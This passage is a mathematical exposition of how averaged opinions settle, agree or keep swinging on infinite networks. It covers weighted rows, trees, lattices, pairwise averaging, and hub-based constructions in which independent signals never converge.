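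An infinite row of agents numbered 0, 1, 2, ... shows how unequal influence can be in a network that settles. Agent n puts weight 2/3 on agent n − 1 and 1/3 on agent n + 1. Agent 0 has nobody below, so it puts 2/3 on itself and 1/3 on agent 1. In the long run, the walker must step from n to n + 1 as often as it steps back, so the final weights π(n) satisfy π(n)/3 = 2π(n+1)/3. Each agent's final weight is half that of the agent below, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

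Everyone in this row settles on the same number from every bounded start. However, the squared weights 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, ... sum to 1/3, so with independent signals the final opinion of infinitely many people is exactly as accurate as the average of three signals. Distant agents' opinions are much more accurate for a while. After 2,400 rounds, agent 1,000's opinion is as accurate as the average of about 82 signals, because its influence weights are spread over a stretch of the row that has not yet reached the end. When the weights reach the end, they concentrate on the first few agents, and the opinion's accuracy falls towards that of a three-signal average.

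The starting opinions must be bounded. If agent n starts at 2^n, every agent except agent 0 already holds the weighted average of the opinions it hears, since (2/3)2^(n−1) + (1/3)2^(n+1) = 2^n. Agent 0 moves from 1 to 4/3, and its opinion then rises without limit, eventually by about 1/6 per round.

Changing the weights can make the final opinion more accurate. Let p be the weight on the agent below, which has been 2/3 so far. If p is more than 1/2, each agent's final weight is (1 − p)/p times that of the agent below, and the final opinion is as accurate as the average of 1/(2p − 1) signals.

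| Weight on the agent below | Final weight of agent 0 | Worth of the final opinion, in signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.039 | 50 |
| 0.501 | 0.004 | 500 |

As p approaches 1/2, this number grows without limit. At exactly 1/2, the walk is null recurrent, there are no final weights, and from some starting points nobody's opinion settles. Below 1/2, the walk is transient, with the same result.

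No other choice of fixed weights in a countable population avoids this trade-off between settling from every start and learning the truth exactly. If an agent settles from every bounded start, its final weights sum to 1, so at least one of them is positive and the agent's effective number of signals stays finite. Learning the truth exactly requires that number to grow without limit, but then every influence weight fades to zero, and some starting pattern of 0s and 1s keeps the agent's opinion moving.

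### A source that everyone hears

In the row of agents, agent 0's influence takes a long time to reach distant agents, so opinions across the whole population never come together at a common speed. They do come together at a common speed if everyone directly gives at least a share d of their weight to the same source, which can be a single agent or a fixed weighted average of several.

Each new opinion is then d times the source's current value plus 1 − d times some average of current opinions. The first part is the same for every agent, and the averages can differ by at most the current gap between the highest and lowest opinions, so the new gap is at most 1 − d times the old one. The proof for finite groups is the same, except that d replaces the smallest influence weight. If everyone gives a tenth of their weight to agent 1, the gap falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds,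 however many agents there are.

Agent 1's final weight is then at least 1/10, so the group's opinion is no more informative than 100 signals. Such a source must also have infinitely many listeners, which is impossible on a two-way network where everyone has finitely many neighbours.

The same condition covers many *graphon* models, which describe very large, densely connected networks. Agents in a graphon are the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and a function W(x,y) between 0 and 1 gives the density of links between agents near x and agents near y. Sums become integrals, and the averaging rule is

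f_(t+1)(x) = ∫ W(x,y) f_t(y) dy / ∫ W(x,y) dy.

If W(x,y) is at least d times the integral in the denominator for every x and y, each agent gives at least a share d of its weight to the plain average of the whole population. That average is the common source, so the gap is again multiplied by at most 1 − d each round.

Suppose a network has two communities of equal size, with link density 0.6 inside each and 0.2 between them. Each agent gives 3/4 of its weight to its own community and 1/4 to the other. This is the same as giving half to the whole population and half to its own community, so d is 1/2. If one community starts at 0 and the other at 1, their opinions are 1/4 and 3/4 after one round and 3/8 and 5/8 after two. The gap halves each round.

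A graphon seems to avoid the trade-off, since everyone's opinion settles even though no single agent has any weight. The staged construction fails there because, in the example, each agent hears from the whole population in the first round, which leaves no new agents to bring in later. Large finite networks of this kind agree quickly and accurately, because the final opinion is as accurate as one based on a number of signals proportional to the population. But the model assumes that each person listens to a fixed fraction of the population, so a population ten times larger gives each person ten times as many acquaintances. If people have a few hundred acquaintances however large the society is, infinite networks with finite degrees are the better model.

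### Settling without agreeing

On some infinite networks, everyone's opinion can settle without the population ever agreeing. The simplest example is the infinite tree in which each agent has three neighbours. Cutting the link between two neighbours, A and B, would split the tree into two halves. Suppose everyone in A's half starts at 1, everyone in B's half starts at 0, and each agent averages its own opinion and its three neighbours' equally.

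A's opinion in round t is the probability that a walker that started at A is in A's half after t steps. From any agent other than A, the walker moves one link further from A with probability 1/2, moves one link closer with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays put. It therefore drifts away from A and crosses the link between A and B only finitely often. So A's opinion settles at the probability that the walker eventually stays in A's half for good.

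Let q be the probability that a walker at A ever reaches B. On its next step, the walker may cross to B, stay at A, or move one link further away, in which case it has to come back across two links. So q = 1/4 + q/4 + q²/2, which has solutions 1/2 and 1. The outward drift rules out 1, so q is 1/2.

Let h be the chance that a walker from A ends up in A's half. With probability 1/2 it never leaves. Otherwise it reaches B, and by symmetry its chance of ending up in A's half from there is 1 − h. So h = 1/2 + (1 − h)/2, which gives h = 2/3.

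A therefore settles at 2/3 and B at 1/3. A's other neighbours settle at 5/6, their neighbours further out at 11/12, and so on towards 1. These values stay fixed because each is the average of itself and its neighbours' values. A's, for example, is (2/3 + 1/3 + 5/6 + 5/6)/4 = 2/3.

Mathematicians call an assignment of numbers with this property a *harmonic function*. If every agent in a network with finite degrees settles, their limiting opinions form a harmonic function, because both sides of the averaging rule approach their limits. Conversely, if a network has a bounded harmonic function that isn't constant, agents who start with those values as their opinions never change them and never reach consensus. Agents can therefore settle without agreeing exactly when the network has such a function.

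Lasting disagreement is possible only if the walk is transient. The value of a bounded harmonic function at the walker's position is a bounded martingale, so it almost surely converges. If the walk is recurrent, the walker visits every agent infinitely often, so the value can converge only if the function is equal at all agents.

Transience alone isn't enough, though. The walk on the three-dimensional cubic lattice is transient, but two walkers who start next to each other can be made to move together in every direction except the one in which their positions differ, where they move independently. Their distance is then a recurrent walk on a line, so they are certain to meet and can then stay together. Neighbours' opinions therefore always approach each other. On the tree, walkers from A and B can escape into different branches and never meet.

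The tree is a two-way network with equal weights, so some starting opinions on it never settle. Alternating rings of ones and zeros prevent settling more effectively there than on the line. After 6,000 rounds, a walker is typically about 1,500 links from its starting point, give or take 64, so a ring of ones from distance 1,000 to distance 2,000 has almost all the influence on the agent in the middle. If each ring ends twice as far out as it begins, that agent's opinion therefore swings almost all the way between 0 and 1. On the line, the same rings moved it only between 0.47 and 0.53.

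### Which patterns settle on a lattice

A's final opinion of 2/3 is also roughly the share of ones among the agents within any large distance of A. Around B, the share is about 1/3. On a line or a square lattice, large regions around two neighbours overlap almost completely and so have nearly the same average. On lattices, the averages over large regions determine exactly whether opinions settle.

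On the line, agent 0's opinion approaches c exactly when the plain average of the starting opinions from −n to n approaches c as n grows, which is the same test given earlier for heat on a rod. Heath and Sudderth (1973) prove this in *The Limit of a Random Walk and the Number Theoretic Density* for bounded starting opinions and any aperiodic walk whose steps have mean zero and finite variance. Their result covers the equal-thirds rule and rules under which agents listen to people several places away.

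The proof has two steps. The first uses a local limit theorem, which compares the walker's probabilities with the normal curve place by place, to show that replacing the influence weights with a normal curve changes the opinion by an amount that tends to zero. The second connects averages under ever wider normal curves with plain averages over intervals, using a theorem that Heath and Sudderth derive from a known result about Laplace transforms. If the plain averages converge, so do the normal averages, because a formula that Tsai uses for the heat equation expresses each normal average as a blend of plain averages over different distances. The converse is harder to prove and can fail when the starting opinions are unbounded.

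The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit of its share of the numbers below n as n grows, and with the test, results about density show how opinions behave. Suppose that agents start at 1 if their distance from agent 0 is a prime number and at 0 otherwise. Primes have density zero, so every opinion tends to 0. If agents instead start at 1 when that distance begins with the digit 1, no opinion settles, because the share of such numbers keeps moving between about 1/9 and about 5/9 as n grows. It is about 1/9 among numbers below 1,000 or 1 million, and about 5/9 among those below 2,000 or 2 million.

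Tsai states the test for the heat equation in any number of dimensions, using averages over growing balls instead of intervals. The test also applies to opinions on square and cubic lattices, because the local limit theorem holds there too and allows the same replacement. A stricter version covers the whole population: the gap between the highest and lowest opinions closes if and only if the ball averages around all centres approach the same number at a common speed. Coin-toss starts fail this stricter test because an infinite lattice almost surely contains balls of every size in which everyone starts at 1.

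The test depends on influence spreading in all directions. Suppose instead that each agent on the line listens only to itself and the next agent to the right, with weight p on the neighbour. After t rounds, the weight agent 0 gives to agent k's starting opinion is the probability of k heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Some Tauberian Theorems Related to Coin Tossing* (1978) includes the result that if a starting pattern of 0s and 1s settles for one value of p, it settles at the same number for every other value.

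Convergence of the plain averages no longer guarantees that opinions settle here, because the spread of the walker's position is much smaller than its distance from the start. Suppose the agents to the right of agent 0 start in alternating blocks of zeros and ones that end at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. The average of the first N starting opinions approaches 1/2, and with a mirror image on the left, everyone on the two-way line would settle at 1/2. But near position 1 million, the blocks are about 30,000 agents long. With p = 1/2, agent 0's influence weights reach that position after about 2 million rounds with a standard deviation of only about 700, so they pass through one block at a time and agent 0's opinion swings between values near 0 and near 1.

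Feintuch and Francis find a stronger condition under which a one-way chain settles, in a continuous-time version where each vehicle pursues the one ahead. The average of the first N starting positions must approach its limit faster than 1/√N approaches zero. The pattern of cubes fails this condition because its average differs from 1/2 by an amount of order N^(−1/3), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

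## Why independent signals make opinions settle

The starting patterns that kept opinions moving on two-way networks had rings or blocks that grew with distance. Independent signals almost never produce such patterns. Amir and colleagues consider an infinite connected network in which links run both ways, agents split their attention equally, and the number of links per agent is bounded. They prove that if agents start with independent signals from a bounded range, each agent's opinion almost surely converges to the truth, and so to the same value as everyone else's. Elboim and colleagues prove the same for agents who update at independent random times.

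Opinions can settle even when agents give no weight to their own. If agents on the line average only their two neighbours' opinions, agent 0's opinion depends only on the signals of even-numbered agents in even rounds and only on those of odd-numbered agents in odd rounds. Both sets contain infinitely many independent signals with the same mean, so agent 0's opinions in even and odd rounds approach the same number.

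### How fast influence spreads

Influence weights fade on every infinite two-way network with equal weights, but the theorem depends on how fast they fade. Amir and colleagues show that after t rounds, agent j's influence weight on any agent is at most a constant times d(j)/√t, where d(j) is the number of opinions that j averages. The constant is the same for every infinite connected network.

The proof replaces averaging with copying. Suppose that in each round, every agent picks one of the opinions it hears at random and copies it. The path from an agent's opinion back to its source is then the same random walk that gives the influence weights. So w_t(i,j) is the probability that after t rounds, agent i holds the opinion that started with j. This is at most the probability that any agent still holds j's initial opinion.

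We can bound the chance that j's opinion survives by adding up d(v) over all agents v who currently hold it. This total starts at d(j), and its expected value never changes. An agent v who hears h holders adopts the opinion with probability h/d(v) and then adds d(v) to the total, so v's expected contribution is h. Summing h over all agents counts each holder w once for each of the d(w) agents who hear w, which gives the old total.

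The total therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with d(j) coins and plays fair games until the money runs out. Because the network is infinite and connected, some agent always hears both holders and non-holders, so at least one coin is at stake in every round. A gambler who bets one coin per round on a fair toss still has money after t rounds with probability at most d(j)√(2/(πt)), or about 0.8 d(j)/√t. Larger stakes only bring ruin sooner. This gives

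w_t(i,j) ≤ 0.8 d(j)/√t.

For the equal-thirds rule on the line, d(j) is 3, so no weight in round 10,000 can exceed 2.4%. The largest is about 0.5%, so the bound's constant is larger than this example needs. But no general bound could shrink faster than 1/√t, because the largest weight on the line shrinks at that rate.

The only degree in the bound is the source's, d(j). If every d(j) is at most D, then every weight is at most 0.8D/√t. Because the weights sum to 1, the sum of their squares is also at most 0.8D/√t. An opinion is then as precise as an equal-weight average of at least 1.25√t/D independent signals, and this number grows without limit as t increases.

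### What an opinion is worth after many rounds

The sum of squared weights is easy to calculate for a line or a square grid on which each agent averages only its neighbours' opinions. It equals the probability that two independent random walkers starting from the same agent are at the same place after t steps. Reversing one of the two paths shows that this is also the probability that a single walker is back at its starting point after 2t steps. That probability is close to 1/√(πt) on the line. On the grid it is close to 1/(πt), because the walk's coordinates along the two diagonals are independent walks on a line.

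After t rounds of averaging, an opinion is therefore about as accurate as the simple average of √(πt) independent signals on the line, or πt on the grid. The typical errors below are in units of a single signal's standard deviation.

| Round | Worth on the line, in signals | Typical error | Worth on the grid, in signals | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 18 | 0.24 | 315 | 0.056 |
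| 10,000 | 177 | 0.075 | 31,400 | 0.0056 |
| 1 million | 1,770 | 0.024 | 3.14 million | 0.00056 |

By round 10,000, an agent on the line has indirectly heard 10,001 signals, but its opinion is only as accurate as a plain average of 177, because nearly all the weight stays on agents within a few hundred places of it. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds on the line and 4 times as many on the grid.

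If agents also count their own opinions, the figures for round 10,000 rise to 289 and about 50,000, because each opinion then includes signals from every agent in range rather than from every other agent. On the tree where every agent has three neighbours, the worth of an opinion eventually grows by about an eighth each round.

### Why only finitely many large errors occur

An opinion that is probably accurate in each late round may still not converge, because it could stray from the truth infinitely often. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this almost surely doesn't happen if the per-round probabilities of straying have a finite sum.

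The variance alone gives too weak a bound. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an opinion misses the truth by δ or more is at most its variance divided by δ². On the line, this bound shrinks like 1/√t, so its sum over all rounds is infinite.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller bound for signals from a bounded range. If all signals lie between 0 and 1 and an opinion is worth n signals, then

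P(|f_t(i) − μ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2δ²n).

On the line without self-weight, the chance that an agent's error is 0.1 or more is at most 5.8% in round 10,000 and below one in a quadrillion in round 1 million. For an error of δ or more, the bounds summed over all rounds come to at most 1/(πδ⁴), so the expected number of rounds in which an agent's error is 0.1 or more is at most about 3,200.

On any network that satisfies the theorem's conditions, n is at least a constant times √t. The bounds shrink like exp(−cδ²√t) for some positive c, so their sum is also finite. An agent's error therefore almost surely exceeds δ in only finitely many rounds. Almost surely, this is true for all of δ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the agent's opinion converges to μ. Because there are only countably many agents, almost surely all of their opinions converge to μ.

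The same inequality shows how unusual the rings of zeros and ones are. When the rings ended at powers of ten, agent 0's opinion was about 0.81 in round 31 million. If coin tosses had chosen the starting opinions, the probability of an opinion that high in that round would have been below 1 in 10^1,300.

There is no round by which all agents are close to the truth, because coin tosses almost surely produce arbitrarily long stretches of agents who all start at 1. But such stretches are rare, and in round 10,000 only about 0.8% of agents on the line are off by 0.1 or more.

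Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the signals to have the same distribution, so the proof also works if some agents have much better information than others, provided that the signals are independent, share the mean μ and stay within a common range.

### When agents update at random times

When agents update at random times, the influence weights come from the backward procedure already used for the line, in which one unit of mass starts at an agent and splits when clocks ring. Elboim and colleagues call this the *fragmentation process*.

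The expected share of mass at each agent is the probability that a walker with random timing is there, but this doesn't prove that the mass breaks up. Suppose that each agent on the line listens only to the next agent on the right and copies its opinion. The mass then travels as a single lump. Its position becomes increasingly uncertain, so the expected shares spread out, but each agent's opinion is always a single agent's signal. With simultaneous updates, agent 0 holds agent t's signal in round t, so its opinion never settles, even though the signals are independent and each agent listens to one person and has one listener.

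Elboim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming *square-root decay*, which means that after k rounds of simultaneous updating, every influence weight is at most a constant times 1/√k. Two-way networks with equal weights and bounded degree satisfy this condition. The one-way copying line violates it because one weight always equals 1. The infinite row of agents who give two thirds of their weight to the agent below also violates it, because its influence weights approach fixed positive values. If square-root decay holds and the signals are independent and bounded, every opinion almost surely converges to the truth, whether links run one way or both ways.

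The proof uses two walkers who start at the same agent to measure how well the mass breaks up. They share the clocks, so they leave at the same moment whenever they are at the same agent, but each chooses independently where to go. Given the clock rings, each walker is at agent v at time t with probability equal to v's share of the mass, independently of the other. The expected sum of squared shares is therefore the probability that the two walkers are at the same agent at time t.

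If the two walkers are together at time t on a two-way network, following one walker's path and then the other's in reverse gives a round trip of about 2t steps. Reversing a path changes its probability by at most a factor that depends on the degrees. By square-root decay, a round trip of that length has probability at most a constant times 1/√t. The shared clocks make the two walkers' numbers of steps dependent, but Elboim and colleagues show that the total is still spread over a range of about √t values. The probability that the walkers are together is therefore also at most a constant times 1/√t, so opinions become accurate at the same rate as with simultaneous updates.

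One-way links rule out the reversal. For networks with such links, Elboim and colleagues prove a slower rate, t^(−α), where a single α below 1/2 applies to all networks with square-root decay. They conjecture that the rate holds for every α below 1/2.

A bound on the average still permits occasional clock histories in which a large lump survives. To show that these are rare enough, Elboim and colleagues use more walkers. The expected d-th power of an agent's share is the probability that d walkers with shared clocks are all there. By letting d grow slowly with t, they bound the chance of a large lump by a quantity that shrinks faster than any power of 1/t. In all other clock histories the weights are small, and a relative of Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the signals. For some β greater than 0 and all sufficiently late times, this gives

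P(|f_t(i) − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²t^β).

The proof takes β below 1/20. For an error of 0.1, the right-hand side of the inequality is then still above 1 at time 10^36, so the inequality helps prove convergence but not estimate its speed. Elboim and colleagues conjecture that the probability of one agent holding more than any fixed share of the mass falls exponentially in t. It can't fall faster, because the first agent's clock has not rung by time t with probability e^(−t), in which case all the mass is still where it started.

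The bounds from the inequality have a finite sum over whole-number times, but an agent's error could still exceed ε between those times. Suppose it does so at some moment between times k − 1 and k. With probability at least 1/e, the agent's clock doesn't ring again before time k, so the error still exceeds ε at time k. The chance that the error exceeds ε at some moment in the interval is therefore at most e times the chance that it does at the end. These probabilities also have a finite sum, so errors larger than ε eventually stop.

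### When neighbours meet in pairs

In *pairwise averaging*, each link has its own random clock, which rings once per unit of time on average. When it rings, the two agents on that link both adopt the mean of their opinions. Gantert and Vilkas (2024), in *The averaging process on infinite graphs*, prove that on an infinite connected network of bounded degree, each agent's opinion converges to the truth in mean square, meaning its expected squared error tends to zero. The signals must be independent and have finite variance, but they need not be bounded.

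Gantert and Vilkas's main tool is a puzzle about sharing a drink. One agent has a full glass and everyone else an empty one. When two neighbours meet, they pool their drink and take half each. An agent r links from the first can never have more than 1/(r + 1) of the drink, whatever the order of the meetings. A direct neighbour can get half, and someone two links away can get close to a third but no more. Gantert and Vilkas credit the proof for general networks to Gollin and colleagues, who found it after a question from the pair.

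An agent's opinion at time t is a weighted average of the initial signals. To find the weights, we start with a full glass at that agent and empty glasses at all the others, then run the meetings backwards from time t. Each meeting averages the contents of two glasses in the same way it averaged the two opinions. The share of the drink that ends up with agent j is the weight of j's signal in the first agent's opinion. At most one eleventh of the drink can reach an agent ten links away, so that agent's signal can never make up more than one eleventh of the opinion.

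The rest of the proof shows that the nearby signals fade too. It follows the weight of one agent's signal in everybody's opinion forwards in time. The largest of these weights never rises. If it stayed above some positive number, there would always be a gap between the agents with large weights and those with small ones. Linked agents on opposite sides of this gap would keep meeting, and each meeting would lower the sum of squared weights by at least a fixed amount. This cannot continue forever, so the largest weight tends to zero.

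By the drink bound, any distant signal therefore has only a small weight in an agent's late opinion. Each of the finitely many nearby signals also has only a small weight. The opinion's largest influence weight thus tends to zero, and so does its expected squared error.

This argument gives no rate, but Elboim and colleagues find one for edge-averaging by estimating how fast Q, the sum of squared weights, falls. When two agents with weights a and b meet, Q falls by (a − b)²/2. Let M be the largest weight. A shortest path from the agent who has it to the nearest agent with weight at most M/2 has at most 2/M links, because everyone before the end of the path has weight more than M/2 and all the weights sum to 1.

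The share drops by at least M/2 along the path, so the squared differences across the path's links sum to at least (M/2)² divided by 2/M, which is M³/8. Since Q is at most M, this sum is at least Q³/8, and Q falls at an average rate of at least Q³/16. Q is therefore below √(8/t) by time t. On any infinite network where the process is well defined, an opinion at time 10,000 is thus at least as accurate as the average of 35 signals.

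Elboim and colleagues also prove that Q exceeds 6/√t with probability at most exp(−t/30). With Hoeffding's inequality, this gives a bound for signals between −1 and 1:

P(|f_t(i) − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 3 exp(−ε²√t/12).

For an error of 0.1, the bound drops below 1% after about 47 million units of time. On the line with coin-toss signals, Elboim and colleagues prove a lower bound of exp(−72ε²√t)/80 for late times. So the √t in the exponent is right, but the constants in the two exponents, 1/12 and 72, are far apart.

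These bounds do not involve the agents' degrees. Two agents who meet give each other equal weight, so each agent's total influence over everyone stays at 1. Under the DeGroot rule, an agent with many neighbours can have a total influence far above 1, which is why the earlier theorems need bounded degree.

### Signals with occasional huge errors

Assuming that signals are bounded rules out even the normal distribution, but the assumption is mostly for convenience. Under simultaneous updating, a weighted sum of normal signals is also normal, so the probability of a large error shrinks much as it does in Hoeffding's inequality. Distributions that produce huge errors more often than the normal does are harder to handle.

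A signal has a finite p-th moment if its absolute value raised to the power p has a finite expected value. The larger p is, the rarer huge signals must be. For pairwise averaging, Elboim and colleagues show that if signals have a finite p-th moment with p at least 2, the expected p-th power of an opinion's error at time t is at most a constant times t^(−p/4). By Markov's inequality, the chance of an error above any fixed size shrinks at least this fast.

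The sum of t^(−p/4) over whole-number times is finite exactly when p is greater than 4. Elboim and colleagues therefore show that opinions converge almost surely on every infinite connected network of bounded degree if the signals have a finite moment of some order above four. The same calculation works for simultaneous updating on two-way networks of bounded degree, where the sum of squared weights also shrinks like 1/√t.

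The number four comes from this method of proof, and nobody has shown that opinions fail to converge below it. If the chance of a signal larger than x falls like 1/x³, the variance is finite, so opinions converge in mean square, but the almost sure theorem doesn't apply. If the chance falls like 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite. The expected absolute error still tends to zero, but more slowly.

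Gantert and Vilkas conjecture that a finite mean is enough for almost sure convergence. In *Edge-averaging dynamics on finite graphs*, Zuo (2026) reports that the question was still open in May 2026 and shows that heavy-tailed signals can greatly delay agreement in finite networks.

A rough count supports the conjecture on the line. By the drink bound, a signal at distance r can shift agent 0's opinion by at most the signal's size divided by r + 1, so only a signal larger than ε(r + 1) can shift it by more than ε. The line has only two agents at each distance, so if signals have a finite mean, the expected number of signals this large is finite. Almost surely, then, only finitely many signals could ever shift the opinion this much on their own, and their weights fade over time. A proof would also have to show that many moderately large signals cannot keep combining to cause errors.

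### Correlated signals and exceptional starts

Without independent signals, opinions may never settle. For example, the line could be divided into rings that end at powers of ten, with a separate fair coin toss setting the starting opinion of everyone in each ring. Each agent would still start at 0 or 1 with equal probability, as if they had tossed their own coin. But almost surely, runs of any given length would keep occurring, both of rings that start at 0 and of rings that start at 1. Agent 0's opinion would therefore come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

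Correlation between signals can also prevent learning even when opinions settle. If everyone read the same misleading newspaper before forming an independent impression, all signals would contain a common error. Opinions would then settle at the truth plus that error, because averaging removes only the independent errors.

Opinions can still settle when signals are weakly correlated. Elboim and colleagues note that opinions under pairwise averaging converge in mean square if the signals have the same mean, bounded variances, and covariances that sum to at most a fixed amount for each agent. Suppose the correlation between two agents' signals on the line is 0.9 to the power of their distance. Each agent's correlations with everyone, including itself, then sum to 19. Under the equal-thirds rule, an opinion in round 10,000 is worth about 15 independent signals instead of 289, but this number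 still grows like √t.

Elboim and colleagues suggest that on a lattice, almost sure convergence may require only that the signals be bounded, stationary and ergodic. The last two conditions roughly mean that the signals follow the same statistical pattern everywhere and that their averages over large regions approach μ. The researchers expect a proof for pairwise averaging to need significant new ideas. For simultaneous updating under the equal-thirds rule on the line, Heath and Sudderth's test already implies that opinions converge to μ, because the plain averages of the signals from −n to n converge to μ by the ergodic theorem.

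Independent signals can still produce starting opinions that never settle, but the probability that they do is zero. An infinite sequence of coin tosses could produce the rings of zeros and ones, just as it could come up all heads.

The probability is zero only if the network forms independently of the signals. Coin tosses almost surely give infinitely many agents a 0 and infinitely many a 1. Someone who saw all the results first could arrange the agents along the line to form the rings, and the agents' opinions would never settle.

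## How hubs keep opinions moving

The theorem for independent signals assumes a single upper limit on every agent's degree, which networks with hubs can violate. An agent who averages d opinions has an influence weight of at most 0.8d/√t on anybody in round t. If d is 1,000, this bound stays above one half until round 2.56 million. The bound therefore allows a hub to dominate opinions for a very long time, and a bigger hub to take over before the first one's influence has faded. Elboim and colleagues construct a network where bigger hubs keep taking over in this way, so opinions never settle even though the signals are independent.

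### A hub hears its own signal back

Suppose a hub has a million followers who listen to nobody else. Signals are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the truth is 0, and the hub's signal is +1. In each round, everyone moves their opinion halfway to the unweighted average of their neighbours' opinions.

In round one, the hub hears a million independent signals that average almost exactly 0, and its opinion moves to 1/2. A Bayesian hub would adopt the followers' average and keep it. In the same round, every follower gives half their weight to the hub's +1, so the followers' average opinion also moves to 1/2. From then on, the hub's opinion and the followers' average both stay at 1/2. The hub's one random signal gets half the weight in that average, even though the followers' own signals together gave them nearly perfect information.

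The walker whose position gives the influence weights moves back and forth between the hub and its followers, spending about half its time at the hub. If the hub also has two neighbours who are not followers, the walker can leave through them, but with N followers it stays for about 2N rounds on average.

### A row of stars

In the network of Elboim and colleagues, agents v_1, v_2, v_3, ... are arranged in a row, and each listens to its neighbors in the row. Each v_i is also a hub with N_i followers who listen only to it, and a hub and its followers form a *star*. Agents update at random times and ignore their own opinions when they do, but the argument also works for simultaneous updates.

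The construction sets the numbers N_i one at a time, together with times t_i at which hub v_i dominates v_1's opinion. It starts with t_1 = 0 and no followers for v_1. Suppose the first k stars are complete. A walker who starts at v_1 is certain to reach v_(k+1) eventually, and the time this takes depends only on those k stars. So there is a time t_(k+1) by which the walker has almost certainly arrived, however many followers v_(k+1) will have. N_(k+1) can then be made large enough that the walker, once there, almost certainly stays in the new star until t_(k+1).

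Each stage has a small chance of failure, and Elboim and colleagues halve the limit on that chance from one stage to the next. These limits add up to less than 1%, so with probability at least 0.99 the walker is in the i-th star at time t_i for every i.

Within that star, the walker's position at the hub or at a follower depends on whether it has taken an odd or an even number of steps. With random timing, odd and even become equally likely as time passes. The proof needs only that the parity that puts the walker at v_i has probability at least 1/3. The walker is then at v_i at time t_i with probability at least 0.99 − 2/3, which is more than 1/4, so the expected weight of v_i's signal in v_1's opinion at that time is also more than 1/4.

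### What the agents would see

Halving the chance of failure keeps the proof short but makes the N_i grow faster and faster. Growth by a constant factor is enough, because each hub only needs a large weight at its own time t_i. For example, suppose that v_1 has 100 followers, v_2 has 10,000, v_3 has a million, and so on, and that everyone updates simultaneously and keeps half of their own opinion. The walker takes about 4N_(i−1) rounds on average to reach v_i. After ten times as many rounds, it has almost certainly reached v_i and has only about a 9% chance of having moved on to v_(i+1).

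The table gives the weights of the first four hubs' signals in v_1's opinion. The last column gives v_1's opinion if those hubs start at +1, −1, −1 and +1 and everyone else's signals contribute their average of 0.

| Round | Weight of v_1 | Weight of v_2 | Weight of v_3 | Weight of v_4 | Opinion of v_1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.453 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.453 | 0.043 | 0.000 | −0.49 |
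| 400,000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.453 | 0.043 | −0.41 |
| 40 million | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.453 | +0.45 |

Most of the remaining weight belongs to the dominant hub's followers. There are so many of them that their signals nearly cancel out, except in round 40, when those signals typically shift the opinion by about 0.05.

Between round 4,000 and round 400,000, v_1's opinion hardly changes overall, because v_2 and v_3 happened to start with the same signal. Someone who watched only those rounds would think v_1 had settled. The next hub's signal then moves v_1's opinion to the other side of the truth.

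Coin tosses almost surely give infinitely many hubs a +1 and infinitely many a −1. So v_1's opinion almost surely rises above 0.4 and falls below −0.4 infinitely often. The same is true of every other agent, because a walker from anywhere in the network eventually reaches the same dominant star. Any two agents' opinions therefore grow closer while both keep moving.

These swings occur because the network gives a few signals enormous weight, one after another. The signals have no pattern, whereas the swings on the line depended on starting opinions arranged in rings of zeros and ones.

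### Why no limit can exist

The general proof, for the network of Elboim and colleagues, doesn't use these numbers. Let s_i be the signal of hub v_i. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is independent of all other signals and of the clocks. The average value of f_t(v_1) × s_i is therefore the expected weight of v_i's signal in v_1's opinion at time t. At time t_i, this expected weight is at least 1/4.

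Suppose v_1's opinion approached some limit F, which may depend on the signals and the clocks. It's enough to assume convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of a gap larger than any fixed size tends to zero. Opinions always lie between −1 and 1, so the average gap between f_t(v_1) and F also tends to zero. The average value of F × s_i, written c_i, must then be above 1/5 for every sufficiently late hub.

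Bessel's inequality limits how many independent signals a bounded quantity can be correlated with. For any n,

0 ≤ E[(F − Σ c_i s_i)²] = E[F²] − Σ c_i²,

where both sums run over the first n hubs. The equation follows from multiplying out the square, because the product of two different hubs' signals averages 0. Since F lies between −1 and 1, the sum of the c_i² can't exceed 1. But each late hub adds more than 1/25 to that sum, so 25 of them already exceed the limit. Hence v_1's opinion has no limit.

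Elboim and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently, adding up the covariances c_i rather than their squares and treating the variance of F as an upper bound on the total. That bound is not valid in general. For example, the plain average of n signals has variance 1/n, but its covariances with those signals add up to 1. The squares of those covariances add up to 1/n, which is consistent with Bessel's inequality. Using squares fixes the proof, so the result still holds.

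### Each influence fades, but the largest does not

The weight in each hub's column of the table eventually shrinks to zero, as it must on any infinite connected two-way network with equal weights. But every row contains a weight of 0.453. The influence of each agent j on v_1 vanishes, but the largest influence on v_1 does not, because a different agent has it each time.

This difference also appears in the theory of summing sequences. *Remarks on the Borel Property* (Hill, 1954) studies which averaging methods assign the value 1/2 to almost every sequence of 0s and 1s, meaning with probability 1 if coin tosses produce the sequence. One method that fails gives the k-th term a weight proportional to e^k. As the sequence gets longer, any given term's share of the average shrinks to zero, but the newest term always has about 63% of the weight, so the average never settles. In the row of stars,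 each new dominant hub corresponds to the newest term.

The effective number of signals shows how little v_1 learns. It is about five in each of the four rounds in the table. Between those rounds, it rises to about eight when two hubs share the influence, then falls again. It never goes much higher, even though v_1's opinion eventually includes the signals of millions of people.

Pairwise averaging avoids this, because a distant hub can never dominate an opinion. The drink-sharing bound that Gantert and Vilkas use limits a signal r links away to at most 1/(r + 1) of an opinion. In the example, v_4 is three links from v_1 and has a weight of 0.453 in round 40 million. v_100, which is 99 links away, will eventually have the same weight, but under pairwise averaging its weight could never exceed 1%.

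### When opinions converge in mean square

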